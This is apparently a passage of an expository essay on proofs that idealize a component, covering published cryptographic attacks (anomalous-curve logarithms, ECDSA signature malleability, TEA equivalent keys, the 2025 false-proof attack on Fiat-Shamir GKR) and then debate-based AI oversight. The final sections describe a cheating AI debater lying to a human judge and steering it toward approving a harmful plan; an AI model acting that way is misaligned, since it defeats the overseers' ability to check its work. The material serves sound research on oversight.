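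Coretti, Dodis and colleagues found the same discrepancy in basic uses of hash functions in *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (2019). For example, any function on N points has a circuit of size at most N³ᐟ⁴ that inverts it with constant probability, whereas in the plain random oracle model that amount of work would succeed with probability about N⁻¹ᐟ⁴. They also proved that designers can defeat attacks that rely on precomputed advice by adding a salt to every random oracle query. The salt is a public random string chosen after the attacker has computed the advice.

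Adding the salt only at the start is less effective for hash functions that process their input in blocks, as SHA-256 does. With m-bit outputs, a circuit of size about 2ᵐᐟ³ can still find collisions for any salt. For 256-bit outputs, this is about 2⁸⁵, compared with the ordinary collision bound of 2¹²⁸. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input* that the plain model often suggests security levels that no real hash function can achieve against attackers with advice.

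### Elliptic curves with exactly p points

An elliptic curve modulo a prime p usually has slightly more or fewer than p points. Having exactly p points is a defect, because it lets an attacker compute discrete logarithms almost as quickly as honest users can compute powers. Igor Semaev, Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki, and Nigel Smart discovered this in the late 1990s.

The attack replaces arithmetic modulo p with arithmetic modulo p². On a curve with p points, raising a point P to the power p − 1 gives its inverse, which has the same x-coordinate as P modulo p. Modulo p², the two x-coordinates usually differ, by a multiple of p. The attacker divides this difference by p and then by the difference between the y-coordinates, working modulo p. The result is a number λ(P). The function λ turns multiplication of points into addition of numbers, so λ(gᵘ) = u · λ(g). The attacker can therefore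 find an unknown exponent u by dividing λ(gᵘ) by λ(g).

For example, the curve y² = x³ + 3x + 2 has five points modulo 5. Suppose g = (1, 1) and the attacker wants to find which power of g equals (2, 1).

1. Modulo 25, the attacker uses the curve y² = x³ + 3x + 7, which is the same curve modulo 5. (Keeping the constant 2 happens to give differences of zero.) The points (1, 6) and (2, 11) lie on it and reduce to the original two points modulo 5.
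2. The fourth powers of these points are (16, 24) and (7, 14).
3. For g, the x-coordinates differ by 15 and the y-coordinates by 18. So λ(g) = 3/18, which is 1 modulo 5.
4. For the target, the differences are 5 and 3, so λ is 1/3, which is 2 modulo 5.
5. The exponent is 2/1 = 2, and squaring g does give (2, 1).

The attack uses the coordinates of points, and it works because the number of points on the curve equals the prime p. When p is 256 bits long, the attack takes about a thousand group operations, while a generic attack of that length would succeed with probability around 2⁻²³⁶. Most curves don't have exactly p points, so a designer can avoid the attack by choosing another curve.

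Designers could have tested for the defect long before anyone discovered the attack. In 1985, René Schoof published an efficient method for counting the points on a curve, and the test only requires comparing that count with p. But until the late 1990s, designers had no reason to think the comparison mattered. A designer who chose a curve at random would probably have been safe anyway. The number of points can take roughly 4√p different values, so a random curve with a 256-bit prime has exactly p points with probability on the order of 2⁻¹²⁸.

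### Two valid signatures in ECDSA

ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. It works in a group of prime order n with generator g. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is Y = gᵈ. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a random number k and computes the point R = gᵏ. The signature consists of r, the x-coordinate of R modulo n, and s = (h + rd)/k modulo n. The verifier computes g^(h/s) · Y^(r/s) and checks that its x-coordinate modulo n equals r. For a correct signature, the computed point is R, so the check passes.

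Now suppose someone replaces s with −s. Both exponents in the verifier's calculation change sign, so the verifier obtains R⁻¹ instead of R. These two points share an x-coordinate, so (r, −s) is also a valid signature on the message. Anyone can produce it from the original signature without knowing the secret key.

This trick is not a forgery under the standard definition, which requires a signature on a new message. It does violate a stronger definition, which also forbids new signatures on messages the signer has already signed. Stern, Pointcheval and colleagues (2002), in *Flaws in Applying Proof Methodologies to Signature Schemes*, pointed out that Daniel Brown's security proof for ECDSA in the generic group model also rules out the second signature, even though ECDSA allows it. In the model, R and R⁻¹ have unrelated random labels, so the altered signature would be valid with a probability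 of only about 1/n.

This defect was easy to test for from the start. The formula for inverses appears in any introduction to elliptic curves, and the test needs only one signature and one subtraction. Switching curves would not help, because ECDSA has this property on all the usual ones. The older scheme DSA, which uses integers modulo a prime, lacks it because a number and its inverse share no comparable part.

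The second signature can cause trouble when a system treats signatures as unique. Early Bitcoin software identified each transaction by a hash that covered its signatures, so a third party could change a pending transaction's identifier by substituting the second signature. Developers later dealt with this substitution by having the software relay only transactions whose signatures use the smaller of s and n − s.

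### Equivalent keys in TEA

A block cipher uses a key to encrypt blocks of a fixed length. Designers can build a hash function from one, for instance by using each message block as a key to encrypt the previous hash value. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton analysed 64 basic constructions of this type in *Black-Box Analysis of the Block-Cipher-Based Hash-Function Constructions from PGV*. They treated the cipher as ideal, with an independent random permutation for each key.

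Only 20 of the 64 constructions were collision resistant. An attacker can break the other 44 with at most two queries, even when the cipher is ideal. One of them, for example, produces a hash that depends only on the last block of the message. If someone broke this construction with a real cipher, the fault would lie in the construction, not the cipher. For twelve of the secure constructions, with an ideal cipher whose keys and blocks are n bits long, an attacker making q queries provably finds a collision with probability at most q(q + 1)/2ⁿ. An attack on one of these that needed far fewer queries than the bound implies would point to a defect in the cipher.

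The Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) has this kind of problem. David Wheeler and Roger Needham published it in 1994. It encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 128-bit key made up of four 32-bit words. In each step, TEA adds one key word to a number and a second key word to another number, both modulo 2³². It then combines the two sums with XOR, which gives 1 in each bit position where they differ.

Flipping the top bit of the first key word changes only the top bit of the first sum, because addition modulo 2³² discards any carry beyond that position. Flipping the top bit of the second key word has the same effect on the second sum. When both bits are flipped, XOR cancels the changes and the encryption stays the same. The same is true of the third and fourth key words, so every key has three other equivalent keys.

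TEA's equivalent keys barely weaken encryption with a secret key, since they reduce the number of effectively different keys only from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹²⁶. But they break a hash function that uses the message as the key, because anyone can change two bits of the message without changing the hash. With an ideal cipher of the same size, two given keys would encrypt a given block identically with a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁴.

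Microsoft used TEA in this way in a revised version of the first Xbox, to check that nobody had altered the console's startup code. Hackers flipped the top bits of a suitable pair of words in that code. The hash stayed the same, but one of the changes redirected a jump instruction, which let them run their own software.

Black and colleagues warned that their results should not reassure anyone who uses a cipher with significant structure, such as weak keys. Microsoft could have checked TEA for equivalent keys by trying all 8,128 ways to flip two bits of a 128-bit key, which takes a computer only a moment. Comparing random pairs of keys would almost certainly have missed them. But nobody needed to run the test, because John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had published TEA's equivalent keys in 1996, five years before the Xbox went on sale.

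## Attacks that work against every real replacement

Microsoft could have repaired the Xbox's startup check by replacing TEA with a cipher that has no equivalent keys. But an attacker can break some schemes whatever real component the designer chooses, even though these schemes have a valid security proof with an ideal component. Cryptographers call such schemes uninstantiable.

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. They were challenging what they described as a widespread belief about what random-oracle proofs show.

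### A signature scheme that fails with every hash function

A scheme that leaks its secret key only when it detects SHA-256 is easy to repair, because the designer can switch to SHA-3 or mix a random constant into the hash. Canetti and colleagues built a scheme that neither change can repair. It fails with any family of hash functions the designer picks, even if the designer then selects one member at random by publishing a random string, called the seed.

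The construction starts with any secure signature scheme and adds one rule. Before signing a message x, the signer runs x as a computer program with x itself as the input. If the output equals the hash of x, the signer returns the secret key. The verifier runs the same test and accepts any signature on a message that passes it. For all other messages, both follow the original scheme.

With a random oracle, the rule almost never applies. To trigger it, an attacker has to find a program x whose output on x equals the oracle's answer on x. The text of x determines the program's output, and the oracle's answer is random until someone queries it. With 256-bit answers, the two agree with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so 2⁸⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. Copying the oracle's answer into the program doesn't help, because that changes the program, and so the oracle's input. If the signer instead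 tested every program on the input zero, an attacker could look up the oracle's answer at zero and write a program that prints it.

With a real hash function H, the attacker submits the code of H, including the seed, as the message. Running this code on its own text gives the hash of that text, so the test succeeds and the signer returns the secret key. An attacker who only wants a forgery does not need the signer, because the verifier accepts any string as a signature on this message.

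The signer's running time remains a difficulty. An efficient signer must finish within some fixed power of its input length, but no single power is enough to run every efficient hash function. Canetti and colleagues first allowed the signer to run each program for up to n^(log n) steps, where n is the input length. This limit eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. For a one-kilobyte program (2¹³ bits), it is 2¹⁶⁹ steps.

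They made the signer efficient again with Silvio Micali's proof system, in which a short proof shows that a program accepts an input within a given number of steps. The time to check the proof depends on the logarithm of that limit, which is 169 in the example, while the time to produce it depends on how long the program actually runs. The attacker now sends the program with a proof that it passes the test, and the signer checks only the proof. Real hash functions are fast, so the attacker can produce the proof quickly.

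The construction works even though Micali's system also relies on a random oracle, and replacing that oracle with a real hash function might make it possible to prove false claims. The modified scheme is secure with a random oracle because nobody can feasibly prove a false claim in that setting. With a real hash function, the attacker only needs to prove a true claim, and proofs of true claims are accepted whatever function replaces the oracle.

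### The property that the attack uses

The attack requires only that H has code short enough to send and fast enough to run, which is true of every hash function a designer could use. It needs no collision or pattern in the outputs, so it would work just as well on a function whose outputs pass every statistical test.

Canetti and colleagues traced the problem to a more general fact, that no family of real hash functions resists every evasive relation when inputs can be as long as the seed. A relation between inputs and outputs is evasive if nobody can feasibly find an input that satisfies it together with a random oracle's answer. For any family, one such relation pairs each seed s with the output that the function with seed s gives on input s. A random oracle's answer satisfies this relation only by luck, but anyone who knows a real function's seed can satisfy it by submitting the seed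 as the input.

Kobbi Nissim showed that if an evasive relation is efficient to check and is fixed before the functions are chosen, some family of functions resists it. The seed must be long, a little over eight kilobytes for 256-bit inputs and outputs. A designer may therefore be able to find a hash function that works for one known protocol, even though no function works for every protocol.

Canetti and colleagues admitted that their schemes were "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had the same problem. For many years, the usual reply to their result was that no sensible designer would tell a signer to run its messages as programs. Other researchers later found interactive protocols that, when made non-interactive, fail with every hash function, but these were also contrived. In 2025, researchers used the same idea to break a standard proof system.

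### The Fiat–Shamir transform

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering random challenges. Suppose the claim is that the prover knows the exponent x in a public value γ = gˣ.

1. The prover picks a random k and sends α = gᵏ.
2. The verifier sends a random number c.
3. The prover answers with z = k + cx, and the verifier accepts if gᶻ = αγᶜ.

A prover who knew c in advance could cheat by choosing z first and computing an α that fits, so the verifier must not reveal c until it has received α.

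The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the verifier's part in the conversation. The prover computes the challenge itself as a hash of the claim and all the messages so far (here g, γ and α). It then publishes the transcript, which anyone can check. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover cannot learn the challenge before fixing everything that goes into the hash.

Leaving a value out of the hash input can make a proof system insecure even with a random oracle. In an example from *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, the prover hashes only α and leaves out γ. A cheating prover can pick α and z, compute c, and only then set γ = g^(z/c) · α^(−1/c). The check succeeds even if the prover does not know which power of g equals γ. This attack works with any hash function. *Unfaithful claims*, by the security firm OtterSec, describes breaks of six proof systems that did not always include their public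 claims in the hash.

The 2025 attack works even when the prover hashes everything it should.

### Proving a false statement

Many modern proof systems work for arbitrary computations, so a user can check a short proof instead of repeating a long calculation. Some blockchain networks depend on them. One popular design uses GKR, an interactive protocol named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The prover claims that a circuit C outputs y on some input w, called the witness. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows how to produce valid-looking proofs of false claims in this system after the Fiat–Shamir transform.

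The attack concerns the start of the protocol. The verifier holds a digest, or short fingerprint, of the circuit C. The prover sends y and a commitment α, a short string that fixes w without revealing all of it. The verifier then draws a random challenge r from a large finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime.

Next, the protocol turns the claimed output y into a polynomial and evaluates it at r. If y consists of two numbers y₀ and y₁, the polynomial is the straight line with value y₀ at 0 and y₁ at 1. The rest of the protocol checks that the circuit's true output gives the same value at r. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so over a field with about 2¹²⁸ elements, a false output passes this step with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸.

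After the transform, r is the hash of the digest, the claimed output and α. Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit C* that computes this hash itself. Given a witness w, C* does the following:

1. It treats w as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment α to w.
3. It computes γ, the hash of w, the output (0, 0) and α.
4. It outputs (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ, so they can't both be zero. The claim that C* outputs (0, 0) is therefore false for every witness.

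The attacker makes this claim anyway and uses the digest of C* as the witness, which makes γ equal to the challenge r. The line for the true output is γ − X, which is zero at X = r. The line for the claimed output is zero everywhere, so the two lines agree at r. In arithmetic modulo 101, for example, if the challenge is 37, the circuit outputs (37, 36), and the line 37 − X is zero at 37. The remaining statement is true, so the attacker can prove it by following the honest procedure.

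A circuit cannot simply contain its own digest, because inserting the digest would change the circuit and therefore its digest. Supplying the digest as the witness avoids this problem. The 1998 construction similarly runs a program on the program's own text.

Khovratovich and colleagues also extend the attack to useful circuits. For any circuit C, input and chosen output y*, they construct a circuit that always gives the same outputs as C, but for which they can "prove" that the output on that input is y*. The new circuit computes the true output y and a number γ, then applies a selector that returns y if its first two inputs differ by one and y* if they are equal. The circuit always feeds the selector γ and γ − 1, so it returns y. The cheating prover claims that both numbers were zero. As before, γ is a challenge that the circuit has computed in advance, and the false claim agrees with the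 truth at exactly that point. Testing the circuit would never expose the problem, because its outputs are always correct.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker chooses the circuit, the witness and the prover's messages, but leaves the verifier and the hash function as the designer specified them. If the designer switches from SHA-256 to SHA-3, the attack still works once the attacker replaces the part of C* that computes the hash.

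The attack works only if the proof system accepts circuits deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates. This makes the result slightly weaker than the one from 1998, in which a single scheme fails with every hash function. Here, each hash function has a version of the proof system that fails with it, but the version may depend on the hash function.

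Fixing the circuit before choosing the hash function doesn't fully solve the problem. Universal circuits run whatever program the prover supplies as part of the witness. Khovratovich and colleagues describe one that contains no hash function, so the attacker supplies the hash computation as a program that can reproduce its own code. This version of the attack needs a very deep circuit and is less practical.

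The attack does not apply to the signature schemes for which Fiat and Shamir devised the transform. Those schemes prove one fixed kind of statement, such as knowledge of a secret exponent, so an attacker cannot supply a circuit of its own. The attack also depends on the fact that the prover in GKR does not commit to the intermediate values of the computation. If the prover had to commit to them, it would need to commit to γ before computing the commitment from which γ is derived. Khovratovich and colleagues knew of no attack on protocols that require such a commitment but warned that one might exist.

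The deployed systems at risk use GKR and accept circuits that can compute the system's own hash function. Arnon and Yogev (2025) say in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that the attack threatens several recent proof systems, some of which secure blockchain networks. In a March conference talk, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) classed it as a theoretical attack with practical implications and listed it separately from vulnerabilities encountered in practice.

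Later attacks also affect designs that are not based on GKR. In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) considers systems in which the prover supplies a program and software converts it into the statement to be proved, usually a list of equations. If the first challenge depends only on the program, an attacker can write a program that generates a statement to fit a proof prepared beforehand. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable to this.

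### Repairs

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested making the hash function too deep for the permitted circuits to compute, or limiting the circuits. They did not know whether either measure would make the system secure. Arnon and Yogev consider the idea impractical, because the verifier must compute the hash too. A hash that is harder to compute than the circuit would defeat the purpose of a short proof.

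One proposed defense makes the challenge slow to compute but fast to check. The prover hashes the transcript to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the transcript and the solution together to get the challenge. The puzzle takes more steps to solve than the circuit has gates, so the circuit cannot solve it. The attacker can't pass the solution in through the witness either, because the attacker has to fix the witness before seeing the puzzle, which depends on the commitment to the witness.

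Bitcoin's puzzles would not be suitable, because a puzzle that takes about ℓ attempts on average can also be solved by one lucky guess, with probability 1/ℓ. In one version of Arnon and Yogev's puzzle, the solver hashes ℓ/2 numbered entries together in a tree and reveals a random selection of λ entries, along with the hashes that link them to the root. Someone who makes at most ℓ/4 hash queries after seeing the puzzle has built at most half of the tree, so the random selection will almost certainly include a missing entry. If they make t queries in total, their chance of success is at most (t + 1)/2^λ.

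Arnon and Yogev analysed the modified transform in an enlarged random oracle model, where circuits can contain gates that query the oracle. In this model, attacks of the 2025 type succeed against the ordinary Fiat–Shamir transform even though the hash function is ideal. The modified transform provably resists these attacks for a class of three-message protocols.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to GKR, because GKR requires a short description of the circuit, and a circuit that contains a random oracle has none. Arnon and Yogev also mention contrived protocols for which their transform still fails. They conclude that a successful attack must "exploit aspects not captured by our model". This conclusion has the same form as the common reading of a random-oracle proof, applied to a larger model. It needs the same caution, because an attack outside the larger model might still work with every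 real hash function.

Fenzi's simpler repair has the prover derive the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. Fenzi proves that the resulting system is as sound as the underlying proof system for ordinary statements. The repair removes the additional danger but doesn't fix any weakness in the underlying system.

The transform is still widely used. Orrù's March 2026 draft specification, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, describes a general procedure for applying it. Some researchers now exclude it from their claims. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) analyzes the interactive protocol but leaves out the transform, citing the 2025 attack.

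### Does this refute the method?

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result meant and published three separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction, because almost any scheme with a random-oracle proof can be changed slightly into one that has an equally good proof and no secure implementation. He also pointed out that the proof loses its connection to hard mathematical problems, since someone might break every real version of a scheme while the problem its proof relies on stays as hard as ever.

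Goldreich regarded the random-oracle method as a sanity check. He thought a scheme that fails with a random oracle should be discarded, but that passing is no evidence that a real version is secure. He suggested leaving such proofs out of publications for the time being, since readers were likely to misunderstand them. Halevi still preferred standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs, because the proofs exclude a broad class of attacks that are often the easiest to find. He also wanted an explanation for the method's apparent success and thought it might lie in an unidentified feature of the published schemes.

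One candidate for that feature is Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition, which requires the protocol to be independent of the hash function that replaces the oracle. The 1998 scheme mentions no particular hash function, so it arguably meets the condition as written. But its extra rule serves only to detect that a real function has replaced the oracle, so a defender of the method can reasonably say that the scheme violates the condition's intent.

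That defence is much harder to make for GKR. Its designers wanted a protocol that could handle general computations, which include computing a hash, and they did not add a rule that detects hash functions. To exclude the attack, the independence condition would have to cover the circuits that users submit as well as the protocol. The mailing-list post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)* considers this interpretation and tentatively accepts that circuits chosen independently of the hash function might be safe. It then asks, with heavy irony, how anyone would know that they had been chosen that way.

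*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the attack as extending a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations" and says it is unlikely to lead to practical attacks. The post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), on Matthew Green's blog, is more critical of ideal models and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in the real world.

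"Contrived" is a weaker objection to the 2025 attack than it was to the 1998 result. In 1998, the designer had to build the weakness into the scheme. In the 2025 attack, only the circuit is contrived, and the attacker supplies it to a system that is meant to accept arbitrary circuits. Under security definitions, failing on strange inputs normally still counts as failing, which is why a forged signature on a meaningless message is a forgery. Schneier's prediction may hold for systems in which a trusted developer chooses the circuit in advance, but it is less reassuring for systems that run programs written by strangers.

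These results therefore refute the claim that every attack on a proven scheme exploits a specific defect in the hash function. They do not affect what the proof establishes about generic attacks. The independence condition is still useful where a designer can check it. Full domain hash, for example, only hashes its messages and never runs them as programs or checks proofs about them, so neither attack applies. But nobody has proved that schemes that avoid these operations are secure. Halevi noted that a safe class of schemes would be hard to define, because the definition would have to separate each ordinary scheme from its modified version.

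### Three kinds of attack

Some attacks on a scheme with an ideal component depend only on the component being real, so they work whichever real component replaces the ideal one. The common reading of the proof omits these attacks. It covers only generic attacks, which the proof rules out, and attacks that exploit a specific defect.

| What the attack depends on | Examples | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
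| Only answers to queries (generic) | Choosing the claim after the challenge when the hash omits it | Changing the scheme or its parameters |
| A particular defect | SHA-1 collisions; equivalent keys in TEA | Replacing the component |
| Only that the component is real | The 1998 signature scheme; the 2025 attack on GKR | Changing the scheme or restricting its inputs |

Replacing the component is a fair way to tell the last two apart only if the attacker can adapt the attack to the replacement. Suppose an analyst finds a false GKR proof in a system that uses SHA-256, switches the system to SHA-3 and submits the same circuit again. The proof now fails because the circuit still computes SHA-256 and predicts the wrong challenge. The analyst might wrongly conclude that SHA-256 had a defect. If the attacker rebuilds the circuit for SHA-3, the attack works again.

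Whether an attack is generic also depends on the model. The 2025 attack is not generic in the ordinary random oracle model, where circuits cannot query the oracle, but it is generic in Arnon and Yogev's model, where they can. The ordinary model does not let the statement being proved involve the hash function itself, although every real hash function allows this.

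## Alignment arguments that assume an ideal overseer or predictor

Some proofs about AI alignment idealize a person the way cryptographic proofs idealize a hash function. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, researchers hope that debate protocols can provide provable guarantees under clear assumptions for training AI systems, as cryptographic protocols do for secure computer systems.

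### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

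A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because a well-trained system would already have raised any better objection.

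Irving and colleagues studied the power of debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the input length. If one system presents evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which make up the class NP. If a second system may reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

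When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is one line long, because the debaters' turns correspond to alternating "there is" and "for every", which is a standard way to describe PSPACE.

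Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. The first system states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second system points to it. The first system then splits that half the same way, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

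Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only". One reason for caution is that the theorem places no limit on either system's computing power. An honest system defending the truth about the primes needs correct counts for enormous ranges, and the best method they cite takes exponential time. A cheating system might therefore win because the honest one cannot work out the answer.

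### The human-judgement oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives debate protocols for a class of problems in which the honest debater runs in polynomial time and still wins against a cheating debater with unlimited computing power.

A human-judgement oracle O represents the judge. O is a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. The task is a computation M, which can be a set of instructions in ordinary language. M receives an input x, runs for T steps and may consult O at any step. Mᴼ(x) is the answer that M gives on x when O answers its questions. Having people check the whole run could require as many as T human judgements.

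Debater A claims that Mᴼ(x) is yes, and debater B claims that it is no. A verifier, a simple procedure that applies the rules, can ask real people questions. The debaters can also consult O, but they do so by predicting what a person would answer, which uses no human time. The simplest protocol has three steps.

1. A writes out a transcript of M's entire run, including the judge's answers.
2. B names one step that it claims is wrong.
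3. The verifier reads that step and the few earlier entries on which it depends. It checks the step, asking the judge at most one question, and A wins if the step is correct.

If the true answer is yes, A can write the true transcript, and every step passes no matter how capable B is. If the true answer is no, any transcript that ends in yes contains a wrong step, which B can find by running M, no matter how capable A is.

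This protocol uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating, so the debater cannot change its story as the debate goes on. Cross-examination also lets the verifier read only the disputed part of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another protocol that uses repeated halving instead, as in the prime example. A states what M's memory contains halfway through the run, and B chooses which half to dispute. A run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, but the verifier has to read all of M's memory in each round.

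### A disputed computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the model with a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M's instructions are to find studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest. The judge decides whether a flaw is clear.

A small version shows how a dispute works. Suppose four studies found changes in exam scores of +9, −2, −1 and +1 points. M queries the judge on whether each study has a clear flaw, adds the results of those without one to a running total, and outputs yes if the final total is positive. If the judge would find a clear flaw only in the first study, the total is −2 and the correct answer is no.

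Suppose A cheats by recording the first study as sound. The total becomes 7 and the answer becomes yes, though all the arithmetic is correct. B points to the entry for the first study, the verifier asks the judge about it, the judge finds the flaw, and A loses. A could instead record all four judgements correctly but add them incorrectly, for example by writing −2 − 1 = 3. B would then point to the addition, and the verifier could check it without asking the judge. Even with 4,000 studies, the judge would answer at most one question.

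### When judges disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats a query to the oracle O as asking a randomly chosen person for their judgement. O then returns yes with some probability, and each answer is independent of the others.

In this version, whenever a step needs a judgement, A states the probability p̂ that the judge would say yes. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they take the fractional part of the sum, which is random as long as either debater follows the rules. They record a yes if this fractional part is at most p̂. B can stop the debate at any step to challenge p̂. The verifier then asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with p̂.

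Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long run, so the theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the judge's probabilities by at most δ on every question changes the probability that M answers yes by less than K times δ. The conference version contrasts two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question: the share of people who say yes, which small errors hardly affect, and whether the number of yes answers is odd. With 1,000 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of misrecording each answer, the second result is wrong about 43 percent of the time.

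The main theorems give the following resource requirements, where S is the memory M uses, l is the length of a question to the judge, and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

| Type of judge and debate | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed answers, without cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
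| Random answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The costs are essentially the same when A first proposes a solution, such as a plan with a written justification, and M checks it.

The number of questions in the last row does not depend on T, but the constant is large. In the original paper, the verifier sets d = ⌈150K⌉ and asks for 192d² log 100 judgements, where the proof's error bound shows that the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, d is 150, so the verifier needs

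192 · 150² · ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

judgements to settle one dispute. For K = 10 it needs about 2 billion. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would raise this to 99 percent.

The proof needs so many answers mainly because it requires high precision. For K = 1, the verifier rejects p̂ if it differs from the observed share by 1/600 or more, and the proof needs the observed share to be within 1/1,200 of the true probability. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 2 million answers would give this precision with 98 percent confidence, so a tighter calculation would reduce the number of answers by roughly a factor of ten.

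Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using a slightly different protocol with different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. The figure of 19.9 million judgements is therefore specific to the published protocol, and fewer may be enough. Later work such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the judge's workload using a measure called debate query complexity.

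### A guarantee that holds for every judge

A random-oracle proof bounds only an attacker's average success over all hash functions. The debate theorems instead fix the oracle O first and then cover every possible cheating debater, including one that knows everything about O. They hold for every deterministic O, and for every randomized O at which M is K-Lipschitz.

Bellare and Rogaway could justify instantiation only by experience, but the debate proof still holds when a real judge replaces the oracle, as long as the judge behaves like some function O. The proof never chooses the oracle's answers and never needs to see the cheating debater's questions. An honest debater only has to run M and consult O. A cheating debater who had studied all the judge's prejudices still could not get a wrong step past the check, because a step is wrong only if it differs from what this judge would say.

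The same fact limits the theorem's guarantee. The protocol recovers Mᴼ(x), the answer M would give if it ran in full with this judge. If most people would overlook the flaw in the first caffeine study, then Mᴼ(x) is yes, the debater who defends yes counts as honest, and the protocol reliably returns a wrong conclusion about caffeine.

A separate premise brings in the ideal overseer by assuming that M, run in full with the actual judge, would give a correct or safe answer. This premise is especially hard to satisfy when the debater proposes the plan that M checks. If the judge would approve every step of some harmful plan, then approving that plan is the correct result under the theorem. The debater chooses part of what the system has to check, as the prover does in the 2025 attack on GKR.

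The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. The theorem shows that an efficient honest strategy exists and wins, but not that training will find it.

### Why the judge has to be a black box

Complexity theorists have known since about 1990 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. This result, called IP = PSPACE, does not show that a second debater is unnecessary when the judge is human, because its proof requires rewriting the whole computation as algebra, and nobody can rewrite a human's judgment that way.

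The rewriting turns "x and y" into the product xy, and "x or y" into 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also evaluate them at other values, such as x = 17, in a large finite field. A prover who lies about the computation will almost certainly give an inconsistent value at a random point. GKR uses the same idea.

If M consults a judge, the rewriting would need an algebraic formula for the judge. That formula would have to accept values other than 0 and 1, but a person who can say whether a study is flawed has no answer to a version of the question in which one of the bits is 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation and all the parties can consult certain black boxes. If the black box is a random oracle, the equality fails with probability 1.

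A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, no matter which oracle it is. The PSPACE result for debate relativizes because one debater chooses the statements that follow "there is", the other chooses those that follow "for every", and the argument still works if the final check consults an oracle. A proof about human judges should normally relativize too, because we can ask people questions but have no code or formula for them.

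This is a rule of thumb, and some kinds of additional structure can make a second debater unnecessary. For example, *How to Avoid Debate* presents single-prover protocols for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers. A proof that relativizes may still not be relevant, since a theorem can hold for every oracle and still assume too much about the debaters.

Black-box methods are often a limitation in cryptography, as Dodis and colleagues found for full domain hash, but the same restriction allows a theorem about debate to apply to people.

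### Judges who do not behave like an oracle

A judge can be ignorant or prejudiced and still fit the model, as long as each answer depends only on the question. Many real judges' answers depend on other things too. The UK AI Security Institute lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

The question can include some of the context that affects people's answers. For example, people might judge a study more harshly if its description calls a problem a violation rather than a departure from the plan. The two descriptions then count as different questions, which O can answer differently. The theorem still applies if M's instructions fix the wording, although M may give a worse answer with one wording than with the other.

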